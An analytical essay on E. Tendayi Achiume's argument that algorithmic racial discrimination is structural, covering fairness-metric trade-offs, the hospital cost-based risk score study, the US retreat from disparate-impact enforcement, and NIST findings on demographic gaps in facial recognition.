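# E. Tendayi Achiume on structural and intersectional racial discrimination by algorithms

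## Achiume's argument that algorithmic discrimination is structural

E. Tendayi Achiume is a professor of law at Stanford University who studies human rights, refugees and migration. In November 2017, the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, appointed her Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who monitors the subject for the Council. She was the first woman in the post since its creation in 1993, according to Stanford Law School's *E. Tendayi Achiume*, and she held it until late 2022. The Promise Institute's *Former UN Special Rapporteur on Racism* says the work includes country visits, letters to governments about alleged violations, and yearly thematic reports. The UN does not pay rapporteurs. Their reports do not bind states, but they give guidance on what existing treaties require, and those treaties bind the states that joined them.

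Achiume set out her main argument about algorithms in *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (2020), a report to the Council. She argues that racial discrimination by predictive systems comes from the social order in which people design and use them, so better data and code alone cannot end it.

Achiume wrote the report partly because UN debate on technology had paid little attention to race. *Nothing is Inevitable!* (2020), by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, records her "deep frustration", expressed at a university event in July 2020, that discussion centred on privacy and free expression and pushed equality to the margins. Human rights analysts who did connect race with technology mostly wrote about online hate and racist groups' use of social media. Achiume also wanted to cover hiring, health care, welfare and policing. She drew on interviews,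 public submissions and expert meetings, whose hosts included two centres at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she then taught. She left migrants and refugees mostly to separate reports on digital borders, meaning border and immigration control that relies on databases, biometrics and automated decisions.

### From design choices to discriminatory structures

Achiume's argument starts with design. She points out that developers' decisions about how a system will reach its goal affect how benefits and burdens are distributed. A relevant and seemingly harmless criterion can act as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can stand in for race. One of her examples is a hospital risk score that used past medical costs to measure medical need.

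Data then carry past inequality into new decisions. The Los Angeles police used a program called PredPol to search ten years of crime records and forecast where crime would occur over the next twelve hours. Officers had compiled those records while watching Black and Latino neighbourhoods more closely than others, so the records partly measured police attention. The forecasts sent officers back to the same streets, where they would record more offences, even if nobody intended a racial result.

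Achiume next asks who makes the choices and what they gain. She describes an industry with few women and few members of racial minorities in senior positions, and expects its products to reproduce that exclusion. Companies mostly seek profit without racist aims, but she argues that in an economy already unequal by race, the profitable choice will typically fit the inequality and often deepen it. She also says that the most influential firms are concentrated in Silicon Valley and that its values shape technology worldwide. But of the seven "super platforms" she names, Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington state, and Tencent and Alibaba in China. This weakens her point about one region's culture, though not her point that power is concentrated in a few firms.

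Finally, institutions use these systems on people whose circumstances are already unequal. An error that a well-off person can fix with a phone call may cost a poor person a month's income, and in many countries racial minorities are more often poor. Achiume argues that when several systems affect the same people, they can together form what she calls a racially discriminatory structure, meaning practices and systems that jointly undermine a group's human rights across a whole area of life. Her clearest example is China's treatment of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The authorities collect their DNA and iris scans, search their phones at checkpoints and use cameras that identify them by appearance, while holding large numbers of them in camps. Testing the cameras for accuracy would miss most of what is wrong, and more accurate cameras would make the persecution more efficient.

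### The legal definitions

The structure is one of three forms of discrimination in the report. The others are more familiar:

- Direct discrimination means treating people worse explicitly because of race or ethnicity. An advertiser who used Facebook's old targeting tool to hide housing adverts from users with certain "ethnic affinities" would be doing this.
- Indirect discrimination arises when a rule or system looks neutral but disadvantages a racial or ethnic group without justification, whether or not anyone intends it. Paraguay ran a digital employment service only in Spanish, a language that fewer than half of the country's rural indigenous people speak.

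Achiume bases her legal argument on the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (the Convention). Article 1 defines racial discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference that is based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin and has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. The word "effect" makes proof of intent unnecessary. Achiume argues that the Convention requires equality in substance, and she cites the committee that monitors the treaty, which reads it as covering unintentional and indirect discrimination too. This is her answer to the possible objection that a race-blind algorithm's distinctions are not "based on" race.

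She therefore rejects the colour-blind approach, which leaves race out of the analysis and treats everyone the same even when groups' circumstances differ. A hiring program that ignores race can also undercut a state's lawful affirmative action.

Achiume argues that the analysis must also be intersectional. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of subordination such as racism, sexism and poverty interact, so examining each one alone does not reveal their combined effect. She adopts a definition from an earlier UN text, which refers to the "structural and dynamic consequences" of that interaction. The definition covers both the layers of inequality that several systems of subordination build up together and the burdens that particular acts and policies create where those systems intersect.

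### What a technical fairness test measures

Achiume criticizes the technical approach to fairness, which defines fairness as a measurable property of a model's outputs and then adjusts data or code until the model has it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sorts the usual group measures of fairness into three families. For example, a lender's tool might give each applicant a score S and refuse those it flags as likely to default. D = 1 means the tool refuses the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would in fact default, and A and B are the two groups being compared.

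- **Equal selection rates.** The tool refuses the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).
- **Equal error rates.** Among people who would repay, the tool wrongly refuses the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B). This share is the false positive rate. Among people who would default, it also misses the same share of each group: P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, B).
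- **Calibration.** A given score means the same risk in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every s. For a plain yes-or-no flag, the matching condition is that the same share of flags is correct in each group.

In an invented example with 100 applicants from each group, 50 in group A and 20 in group B would default. The tool below has equal error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
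|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Rightly refused | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly refused | 10 | 16 |
| Share of group refused | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Defaulters missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 80% | 50% |

A refusal is correct 80% of the time for group A but only 50% of the time for group B. To raise group B's figure to 80% while still catching the same 16 defaulters, the tool can wrongly refuse only 4 people in that group. Group B's false positive rate then falls to 5% (4 of 80), compared with 20% in group A. If refusal rates are instead equalized by refusing 50 people in group B, at least 30 of them would have repaid, even if the tool finds every defaulter.

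No cleverer program escapes this arithmetic. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed it as a relation among four quantities, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) discusses. With p for the underlying rate, PPV for the share of flags that are correct and FNR for the share of true cases missed, the false positive rate is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2, the formula gives 0.20 when p is 0.5 and 0.05 when p is 0.2. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which holds unless the groups have equal underlying rates or prediction is perfect. They also showed why calibration conflicts with equal average scores. If scores match real risks, each group's average score equals its underlying rate, so groups with different rates have different average scores.

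In practice, the measures often conflict less than the theorems suggest. *Embracing Contradiction* cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that came close to satisfying the competing measures at once. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to calibrate the scores and equalise the errors of the yes-or-no decisions separately, and applies it to COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. So an engineer can often achieve most of what each measure requires. Somebody still has to decide which shortfall matters more, and the formulas don't explain why 50 people would default in one group and 20 in the other.

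Statistical tests can partly account for intersectionality. Imagine that a tool selects 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men, 30 of 100 white men and 30 of 100 Black women. It selects 40% of each race and 40% of each gender, so testing for race or gender alone shows no disparity. Testing the four subgroups reveals the gap. But Achiume's definition also covers how the burdens came to fall where they do, so comparing subgroup rates is not enough.

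### Where Achiume disagrees with the engineers

Achiume supports this kind of measurement. She writes of a "great need" to scrutinise the quality of engineering, and she wants public bodies to use only systems that outsiders can audit. She also urges states to publish disaggregated data, which are statistics broken down by group. These data are needed to see unequal effects and to fill in the table above, and she criticises some EU countries for prohibiting their collection.

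Achiume denies that "more perfect modelling" of equality will cure inequality. On a weak reading, this is hardly controversial, since few engineers believe that recalibrating a loan model will equalise wages. A stronger reading, that no technical change can ever stop a particular system from discriminating, goes beyond her text, where she describes the problem as "not solely" technological or mathematical. The disagreement lies in her practical demands, which include mandatory racial equality assessments before public authorities adopt a system, decision-making roles for affected communities, and in some cases a ban. A fairness test helps to choose among models, but Achiume also wants the option of using none.

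She supports her criticism of the fairness field with two papers in a footnote. In one, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as courts and employment, and that calling a tool fair by itself is a category error. They describe five "traps", including the framing trap. For example, a developer may guarantee that a risk score keeps racial disparity below some limit, but a judge who follows the score in some cases and overrides it in others can break the guarantee without any change to the code. Their formalism trap concerns the conflict between definitions of fairness shown above, which cannot be resolved by mathematics alone and has to be settled according to the social setting. In a first sift of CVs, a wrongly rejected candidate has no further chance, while a wrongly accepted one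 only takes up the employer's time with an interview, but in criminal justice, false positives keep people locked up.

People who work in the field wrote the paper, and they say that avoiding the traps does not require giving up mathematical definitions. They illustrate their argument with examples but do not measure how often fairness guarantees fail in use.

Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, the other paper in the footnote, interviewed 30 representatives of 28 European civil society organisations. Many of these groups focused first on the people who suffer discrimination and treated technology as one of several means of discriminating. In the pilot interviews, four representatives did not recognise the term "algorithmic discrimination". The interviews show how campaigners think, but they are weak evidence about whether technical repairs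 work. The paper is also in some tension with Achiume's view, because Gangadharan and Niklas want to move technology away from the centre of the debate, while she warns that it brings discrimination on an unprecedented scale.

Sariola and colleagues have since provided more direct evidence. When they resampled hiring data so that underlying rates matched across groups, the usual measures appeared to show parity. But an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). This supports Achiume's warning about trusting the model's own numbers, but it also supports measurement, because a better measurement exposed the gap. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) argues that breaking results down by group does not correct for inequality already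 built into how people collected the data and defined the outcome. If arrests stand in for crimes committed, for example, a model can pass every test above and still be wrong about the people it scores.

### Which premises need evidence

In her best-known sentence, Achiume writes that technology is "never neutral", because it reflects the values and interests of those who influence its design and use. That may well be true of everything people make. A speed camera outside a school reflects a judgement about children's safety, but that does not make it racist. To show that a system is racially discriminatory, one must also show that it disadvantages a racial group, that the disadvantage impairs a right, and that nothing adequate justifies it. The first two points require facts about a particular system in a particular place, and the third also requires a legal or moral judgement. American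 employment law works this way, as Selbst and colleagues explain. If a group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most favoured group's, that only starts the inquiry, and the employer may then show that the test is job-related and necessary.

The word "discriminate" raises a similar problem. Achiume quotes researchers who call AI systems "systems of discrimination" at their core, because such systems differentiate, rank and categorise. In that sense, a spam filter also discriminates. The philosopher Deborah Hellman, whom Selbst and colleagues cite, argues that a charge of discrimination means *wrongful* distinction, and that cultural context determines which distinctions are wrong. The quotation therefore does not support the claim that AI systems draw wrongful distinctions.

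Some of Achiume's premises are conceptual or legal and need no survey to support them. These are that design involves choice, that choices have distributive effects, and that under the Convention an effect can count as discrimination without intent. Her other premises could be false in a given case. Her claim that homogeneous teams build more discriminatory products is causal, and a diverse team under the same commercial pressure might pick the same bad proxy. She also says that markets reinforce racial inequality "typically" and "in many cases", and *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination*, from UN News, quotes her as saying that technology "typically makes these inequalities worse". Both are claims about frequency. The phrase "makes worse" also requires a comparison, most naturally with the officials, judges and recruiters who decided before,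 whose own bias was often the reason for buying the tool. Her report collects cases in which harm occurred or seemed likely, which can prove that the problem exists in many fields but not what share of systems have it.

At the New York University event, CHRGJ reports, Achiume suggested that the "baseline assumption" should be that new technologies will have discriminatory impacts, because of how people make them and the assumptions behind their design. As a prediction about every new system, this goes further than her evidence supports. It is easier to defend as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Companies hold the code and the data, often protected by contracts and intellectual property law, and have few duties to show that their products comply with human rights, while the people affected must prove their case in court. Presuming a risk until the deployer has tested for it would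 shift the burden to the party with the information, and it fits her call for assessments before adoption. It would also delay systems that would have done no harm, or would have improved on the humans they replace. That delay is easier to justify for a tool that informs prison sentences than for one that schedules bin collections.

### Later UN use of the argument

Achiume's successor, Ashwini K.P., quoted the "never neutral" passage in her own report on AI, *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024). She wrote that the assumption of neutrality is allowing AI to perpetuate racial discrimination, and urged regulators to view AI's effects through the lens of systemic racism. She added that design choices can bias a system even when its data are perfectly representative. Her recommendations are more technical than Achiume's. They include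 regular audits, data-testing protocols and thresholds to guard against racial bias, as well as consultation, remedies and possible prohibitions. Australia's reply, in its foreign ministry's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024), backed a human rights approach and called for diverse datasets, which Achiume thought insufficient by themselves.

Other UN bodies have reached similar conclusions, though not always from Achiume's premise that technology is not neutral. *Fulfilling the economic, social and cultural rights of people of African descent* (2024), by the UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent, describes AI as "inherently neutral and objective" but subject to the views of the people who build and deploy it. It still gives much the same account as Achiume of exclusive workplaces, skewed data and secrecy, which suggests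 that the structural argument does not depend on the claim about neutrality. In October 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in a speech in Geneva that AI and other technologies are already reproducing human biases and "could deepen systemic racism" if people are not careful, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Rights Chief Warns AI Bias, Police Discrimination Are Deepening Systemic Racism* (2026). Achiume had gone further in 2020, describing this deepening as what typically happens.

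## A hospital risk score: how a neutral design choice disadvantaged Black patients

American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on software that scores patients and picks out those who seem to need the most help. Achiume uses one such score to show how a system can discriminate without anyone intending it.

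Her evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study in the journal *Science*. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the software's inputs and scores, together with the patients' later health and costs, data that outside researchers seldom get.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers studied insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as White. The software scored each patient every year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider the programme for any of their patients above the 55th.

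At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier clinical research to estimate that the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

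They then simulated a score without this gap. They replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise it less, because the swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

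These figures also help to correct a garbled sentence in Achiume's report. She writes that the algorithm "failed to identify less than half the number" of Black patients with complicated needs compared with white ones, which literally means that it missed fewer Black patients. She probably meant that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half, as the study's published summary says. This fits the simulation, since going from 46.5% to 17.7% of a group of fixed size is a fall of 62%.

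Comparing selection rates, the simplest of the usual fairness measures, would have made the score wrongly appear to favour Black patients. They accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, but they were also much sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions each against 1.2 for White patients.

### How an accurate score can be unfair

The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. That cost was its target variable, or label, meaning the quantity a model learns to predict. Hospitals used it as a proxy for health, treating high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

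Two hypothetical patients have the same four chronic conditions. The first has a car and paid sick leave, sees her specialists regularly and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The second takes two buses to the clinic and loses wages whenever she goes, so she skips appointments and costs $8,000. Their circumstances stay the same the next year, and the software correctly predicts both patients' costs. If the hospital refers everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000 to a nurse, only the first patient gets one.

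Each condition generates $3,000 of spending for the first patient and $2,000 for the second. The second patient would therefore need six conditions to reach the $12,000 that the first reaches with four. If Black patients are more often in the second patient's position, they will tend to be sicker than other patients with the same score, even though the software has no data on their race.

The same can be written with R for the score, C for the next year's cost and H for the number of chronic conditions. The score is fair about cost if the average cost at each score is the same for Black patients (B) and White patients (W):

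E[C | R, B] = E[C | R, W].

But it is unfair about need if, at the same score, Black patients are sicker:

E[H | R, B] > E[H | R, W].

Both statements were roughly true of the real software. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. An auditor who checked only costs would have concluded that the score was calibrated. Yet among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Given that gap, Obermeyer and colleagues wrote, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

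### Replacing the target

On a technical reading, the developers chose the wrong target and should choose another. To test this, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, leaving out race and changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in data the researchers had kept out of training.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
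|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the high-risk group. This result is a better guide to what a working model can do than the simulated 46.5%. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness.

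The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from historical data. The study ends with plans to build a better version into a later release and does not report what happened in hospitals afterwards.

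### Why equal illness cost less

Achiume's approach starts further back, with why equally sick people received unequal care. Her paragraph on the algorithm does not discuss the reasons, but the study does. Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, because everyone in the sample was insured. Poverty may contribute, by making it harder to arrange transport, childcare or time off work. Race may also matter directly. The researchers cite work on doctors' perceptions of Black patients' intelligence and tolerance of pain, and on distrust of medicine after the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data cannot show how much each of these factors contributed to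 the $1,801 difference.

The manufacturer chose to predict cost, which was normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools. Cost was a reasonable target in some ways, because insurers record it carefully and saving money was one aim of the programmes. The case fits Achiume's claim that ordinary commercial choices can deepen racial inequality. It gives less support to her claim about the culture of technology companies, since very different kinds of organisations made the same choice.

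A patient whom the software passed over could not have compared her score with anyone else's. The hospital and the manufacturer had the relevant data, but nothing in the study suggests that either had compared patients' scores before the researchers did. Obermeyer and colleagues say that such algorithms are usually proprietary, so most outsiders can only guess how a disparity arises.

Some technical researchers want to bring these causes into the model. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study alongside a 2020 *Nature* comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus. Kusner and Loftus recommend causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what. A causal model of the hospital score would have to show that ethnicity affects access to care, which in turn affects cost. They warn that data alone cannot settle which diagram is right, so modellers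 also need experiments and the knowledge of social scientists and affected people. Where ethnicity influences almost every variable, they think an algorithm may only "paper over" a system that needs fundamental change. This is close to Achiume's position, though they reach it from within computer science.

### Colour-blind design and disaggregated data

Achiume points out that the developers considered their software "race-blind" because race was not an input, and she takes this as a reason to reject colour-blind design. She also describes a tool sold by the American company Epic Systems that predicts which patients will miss appointments, using earlier missed appointments and personal details such as ethnicity and religion. Deleting the personal details would not remove the problem, because people miss appointments when they cannot pay for transport or childcare or get time off work, and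 in the United States those difficulties are related to race. In another study she cites, Black patients were more likely to get overbooked slots, and so waited longer when they turned up.

The hospital case supports only part of her argument, however. The repaired models selected far more Black patients than the original did, even though they didn't use race as an input either. The researchers found the problem by comparing Black and White patients with equal scores, which they could do because the hospital's records included each patient's self-reported race. So a developer can reasonably keep race out of a model's inputs, but auditors need it to detect this kind of error.

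This is a strong argument for disaggregated data. Achiume argues that the EU countries that ban its collection cannot meet their obligations under the Convention, and she asks them to change their laws. If such a ban had covered this hospital, the software could have produced the same gap without anyone being able to measure it directly.

Giving governments lists of people by ethnicity can be dangerous, as Achiume's account of the surveillance of Uighurs shows. She therefore argues that people should identify their own ethnicity, and that states should protect privacy and let the groups concerned take part in decisions about the data. These conditions offer little protection under a government that intends to persecute a minority. They are more persuasive in a democracy with independent courts, such as the United Kingdom, whose Race Disparity Audit she cites as good practice.

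Even the hospital study used broad categories. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not let them study intersectional racial and ethnic identities, and their main results do not separate women from men. An intersectional analysis of the kind Achiume wants might examine whether the score did most harm to poor Black women, for instance, but the published averages cannot show this.

### The case for the algorithm

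The hospital study can also count against Achiume. Researchers found a technical fault and largely removed it in tests by technical means, without first reforming American health care. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue more generally that algorithms can be easier to audit than people and can reduce disparities. A doctor may not know why she referred one patient and not another, and nobody can run her decision again with one fact changed, whereas an algorithm has a stated target and a record of the data that went into it. The hospital study, which Mullainathan also co-wrote, illustrates this well.

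The doctors at the hospital did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain (reported P = 0.83). Enrolling the same number of patients by highest predicted illness would have produced 29.2%. The doctors saw the flawed scores, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so these figures don't cleanly compare human judgement with software. But they do suggest that human review is a weak safeguard, and that changing what the score predicts is the better remedy.

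Achiume does not address this argument about the hospital score in her report, but judging by the rest of it, she would probably reply that the repair depended on luck. It happened that independent researchers got rare access, the hospital recorded race, and the manufacturer chose to cooperate. No law she describes required any of this, which is why she wants assessments before public bodies adopt a system. Kleinberg and colleagues could agree, since an algorithm is easier to audit only if someone is allowed to examine it.

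She could also say that the new target has a milder form of the old problem, because a count of chronic conditions depends partly on diagnosis, and people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses. This too is an inference, though Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single precise measure. A better score allocates places in the programme more fairly, but it doesn't make it easier for the second patient in the example to reach the clinic.

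In this case, the objection seems mostly right about the software. An 84% reduction is large, and it would be wrong to delay it until wider reform happens. Achiume's argument is stronger on how such faults are discovered and on the unequal care that remains.

### American law on unintended effects

The hospital score is a clear example of indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call "disparate impact". Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. Federal agencies long interpreted it to cover discriminatory effects as well as intentions. Their enforcement mattered because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over discriminatory effects alone.

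The agencies have largely abandoned that interpretation. An executive order of April 2025 directed the attorney general to review the rules, and on 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026). The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, cut back its use of the doctrine, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively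 make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The most important change for hospitals came on 23 July 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules (HHS, 2026). The rule took effect immediately, without prior public comment (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). If researchers found the same score today, the department would no longer treat its unequal effect alone as a Title VI violation. *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, a Milbank Memorial Fund opinion piece on the earlier Justice Department rule, argues that the earlier rule misrepresents the law and could have profound effects on health policy.

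A separate 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act also addresses bias in health technology, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. A federal court struck down parts of that rule in October 2025, but the parts HHS describes in its notice of the ruling concern gender identity.

Employment law is moving the same way. In June 2026 the Justice Department's legal office concluded that federal hiring guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they disregard an employer's likely intent (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which issued the guidelines, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Neither step repeals the underlying statute.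 Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, still advises employers to test AI tools on their own data and monitor the effects, in an essay in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues).

All this moves federal enforcement away from the Convention, which the United States ratified in 1994. The Convention's definition of discrimination includes effects. Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026) summarises an essay in which four American law professors argue that AI may reinforce group inequalities in ways that current doctrine is "poorly equipped to handle".

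Some states have written their own laws, but the best known has become weaker. Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed to protect people from algorithmic discrimination by placing duties on developers (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026, and enforcement is on hold (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The state replaced the act on 14 May, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026).

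The new Colorado law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover health care, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes limits that would matter for a score like this one. California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, so they would probably not cover the patients whom the hospital sent to their doctors for review. Colorado's law also covers tools that only assist a decision. It requires notice that a tool is in use and an explanation after an adverse outcome. It also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not scores or predictions, and the hospital's cost data were already accurate.

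Colorado's attorney general was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn of 2026. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, the office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. An unintended fault like the hospital's would then be a low priority. The Chamber wants businesses to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, while EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules.

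## Facial recognition: race, gender and the limits of better accuracy

The hospital score went wrong because its developers predicted the wrong thing. Facial recognition has a more obvious target, whether two photographs show the same person, so engineers can count its errors directly and compare them between groups. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, made this comparison for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Achiume cites the test right after her claim that technology is "never neutral".

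### What NIST found in 2019

Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches the threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match. It can wrongly match images of two different people (a false match, or false positive) or fail to match two images of the same person (a missed match, or false negative). Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

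NIST tested two tasks. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single photograph, for example at a passport gate. One-to-many matching, or database search, compares a face with a collection of photographs, for example when police try to identify a suspect. A false match at a passport gate may let an impostor through, while a false match in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

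Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, describe tests on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US government files. False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rates for women were two to five times those for men.

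Achiume quotes a *Scientific American* summary reporting that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one, and that most algorithms picked wrong images among Black women at significantly higher rates when searching a database. The range of 10 to 100 comes from one-to-one matching, while the finding about Black women comes from searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. NIST gives no multiple for the finding about Black women in its own summary.

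The table shows how race and sex can combine in the results for one algorithm, imperial_002. It gives approximate error rates for one-to-one matching of American mugshots at a single threshold. The false matches are between people of the same race and sex.

| | False matches, women | False matches, men | Missed matches, women | Missed matches, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1.70% | 1.21% |
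| Asian | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1.43% | 0.51% |
| Black | 1 in 40,000 | at most 1 in 100,000 | 0.36% | 0.21% |
| White | at most 1 in 100,000 | at most 1 in 100,000 | 0.77% | 0.62% |

Black women had more false matches than either Black men or white women, and American Indian women had by far the most. But the software missed matches for Black people less often than for white people. Grother and colleagues saw the same pattern in the mugshot tests generally. They suggest that this difference may have nothing to do with race, since faces age and the time between two photographs affects how often software misses a match.

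The researchers did not investigate causes, but they noticed that several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. This fits Achiume's view that technology reflects the setting in which people make it, but it also points to a technical remedy. Some developers had already submitted search algorithms whose gap in false matches was too small to detect. One, from the Japanese company NEC, was on many measures the most accurate the agency had tested.

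Defenders of the technology emphasise this last result. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, and *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, both point out that the best algorithms showed "undetectable" differences. This is a good answer to the claim that facial recognition must be biased, but it offers little reassurance to people whose local police bought a different product.

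It also limits a claim Achiume made in *Digital Racial Borders* in 2021. She quotes a warning that "even top performing algorithms" wrongly recognise images of Black women 20 times more often than images of white men. The figure comes from Tamir Israel's 2020 report on borders, *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads*. She does not identify the algorithms, the task or the threshold. A factor of 20 is well within the range NIST found for one-to-one matching, so it may be right for particular products, but it conflicts with the 2019 results if applied to the best search algorithms in general.

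### How far the gap has closed

Large gaps persisted after 2019. According to Verihubs, a technology vendor, a 2022 NIST report described a threshold at which Polish men aged 35 to 50 had one false match in 25,000 comparisons, while Nigerian women aged 65 and over had about one in 35. The second rate is roughly 700 times the first, although the gap combines the effects of birthplace, sex and age. The vendor also says rates of missed matches varied more between algorithms than between demographic groups, so a buyer could gain a lot by choosing a more accurate algorithm.

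NIST now publishes a running comparison of algorithms, *FRTE Demographics*, whose table of one-to-one results dates from March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then measures the false match rate separately for 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and divides the highest rate by the lowest. It also compares East Africans with East Europeans, and women with men. A ratio close to 1 is best. Developers and their customers can therefore see how often a product falsely matches, say, older East African women.

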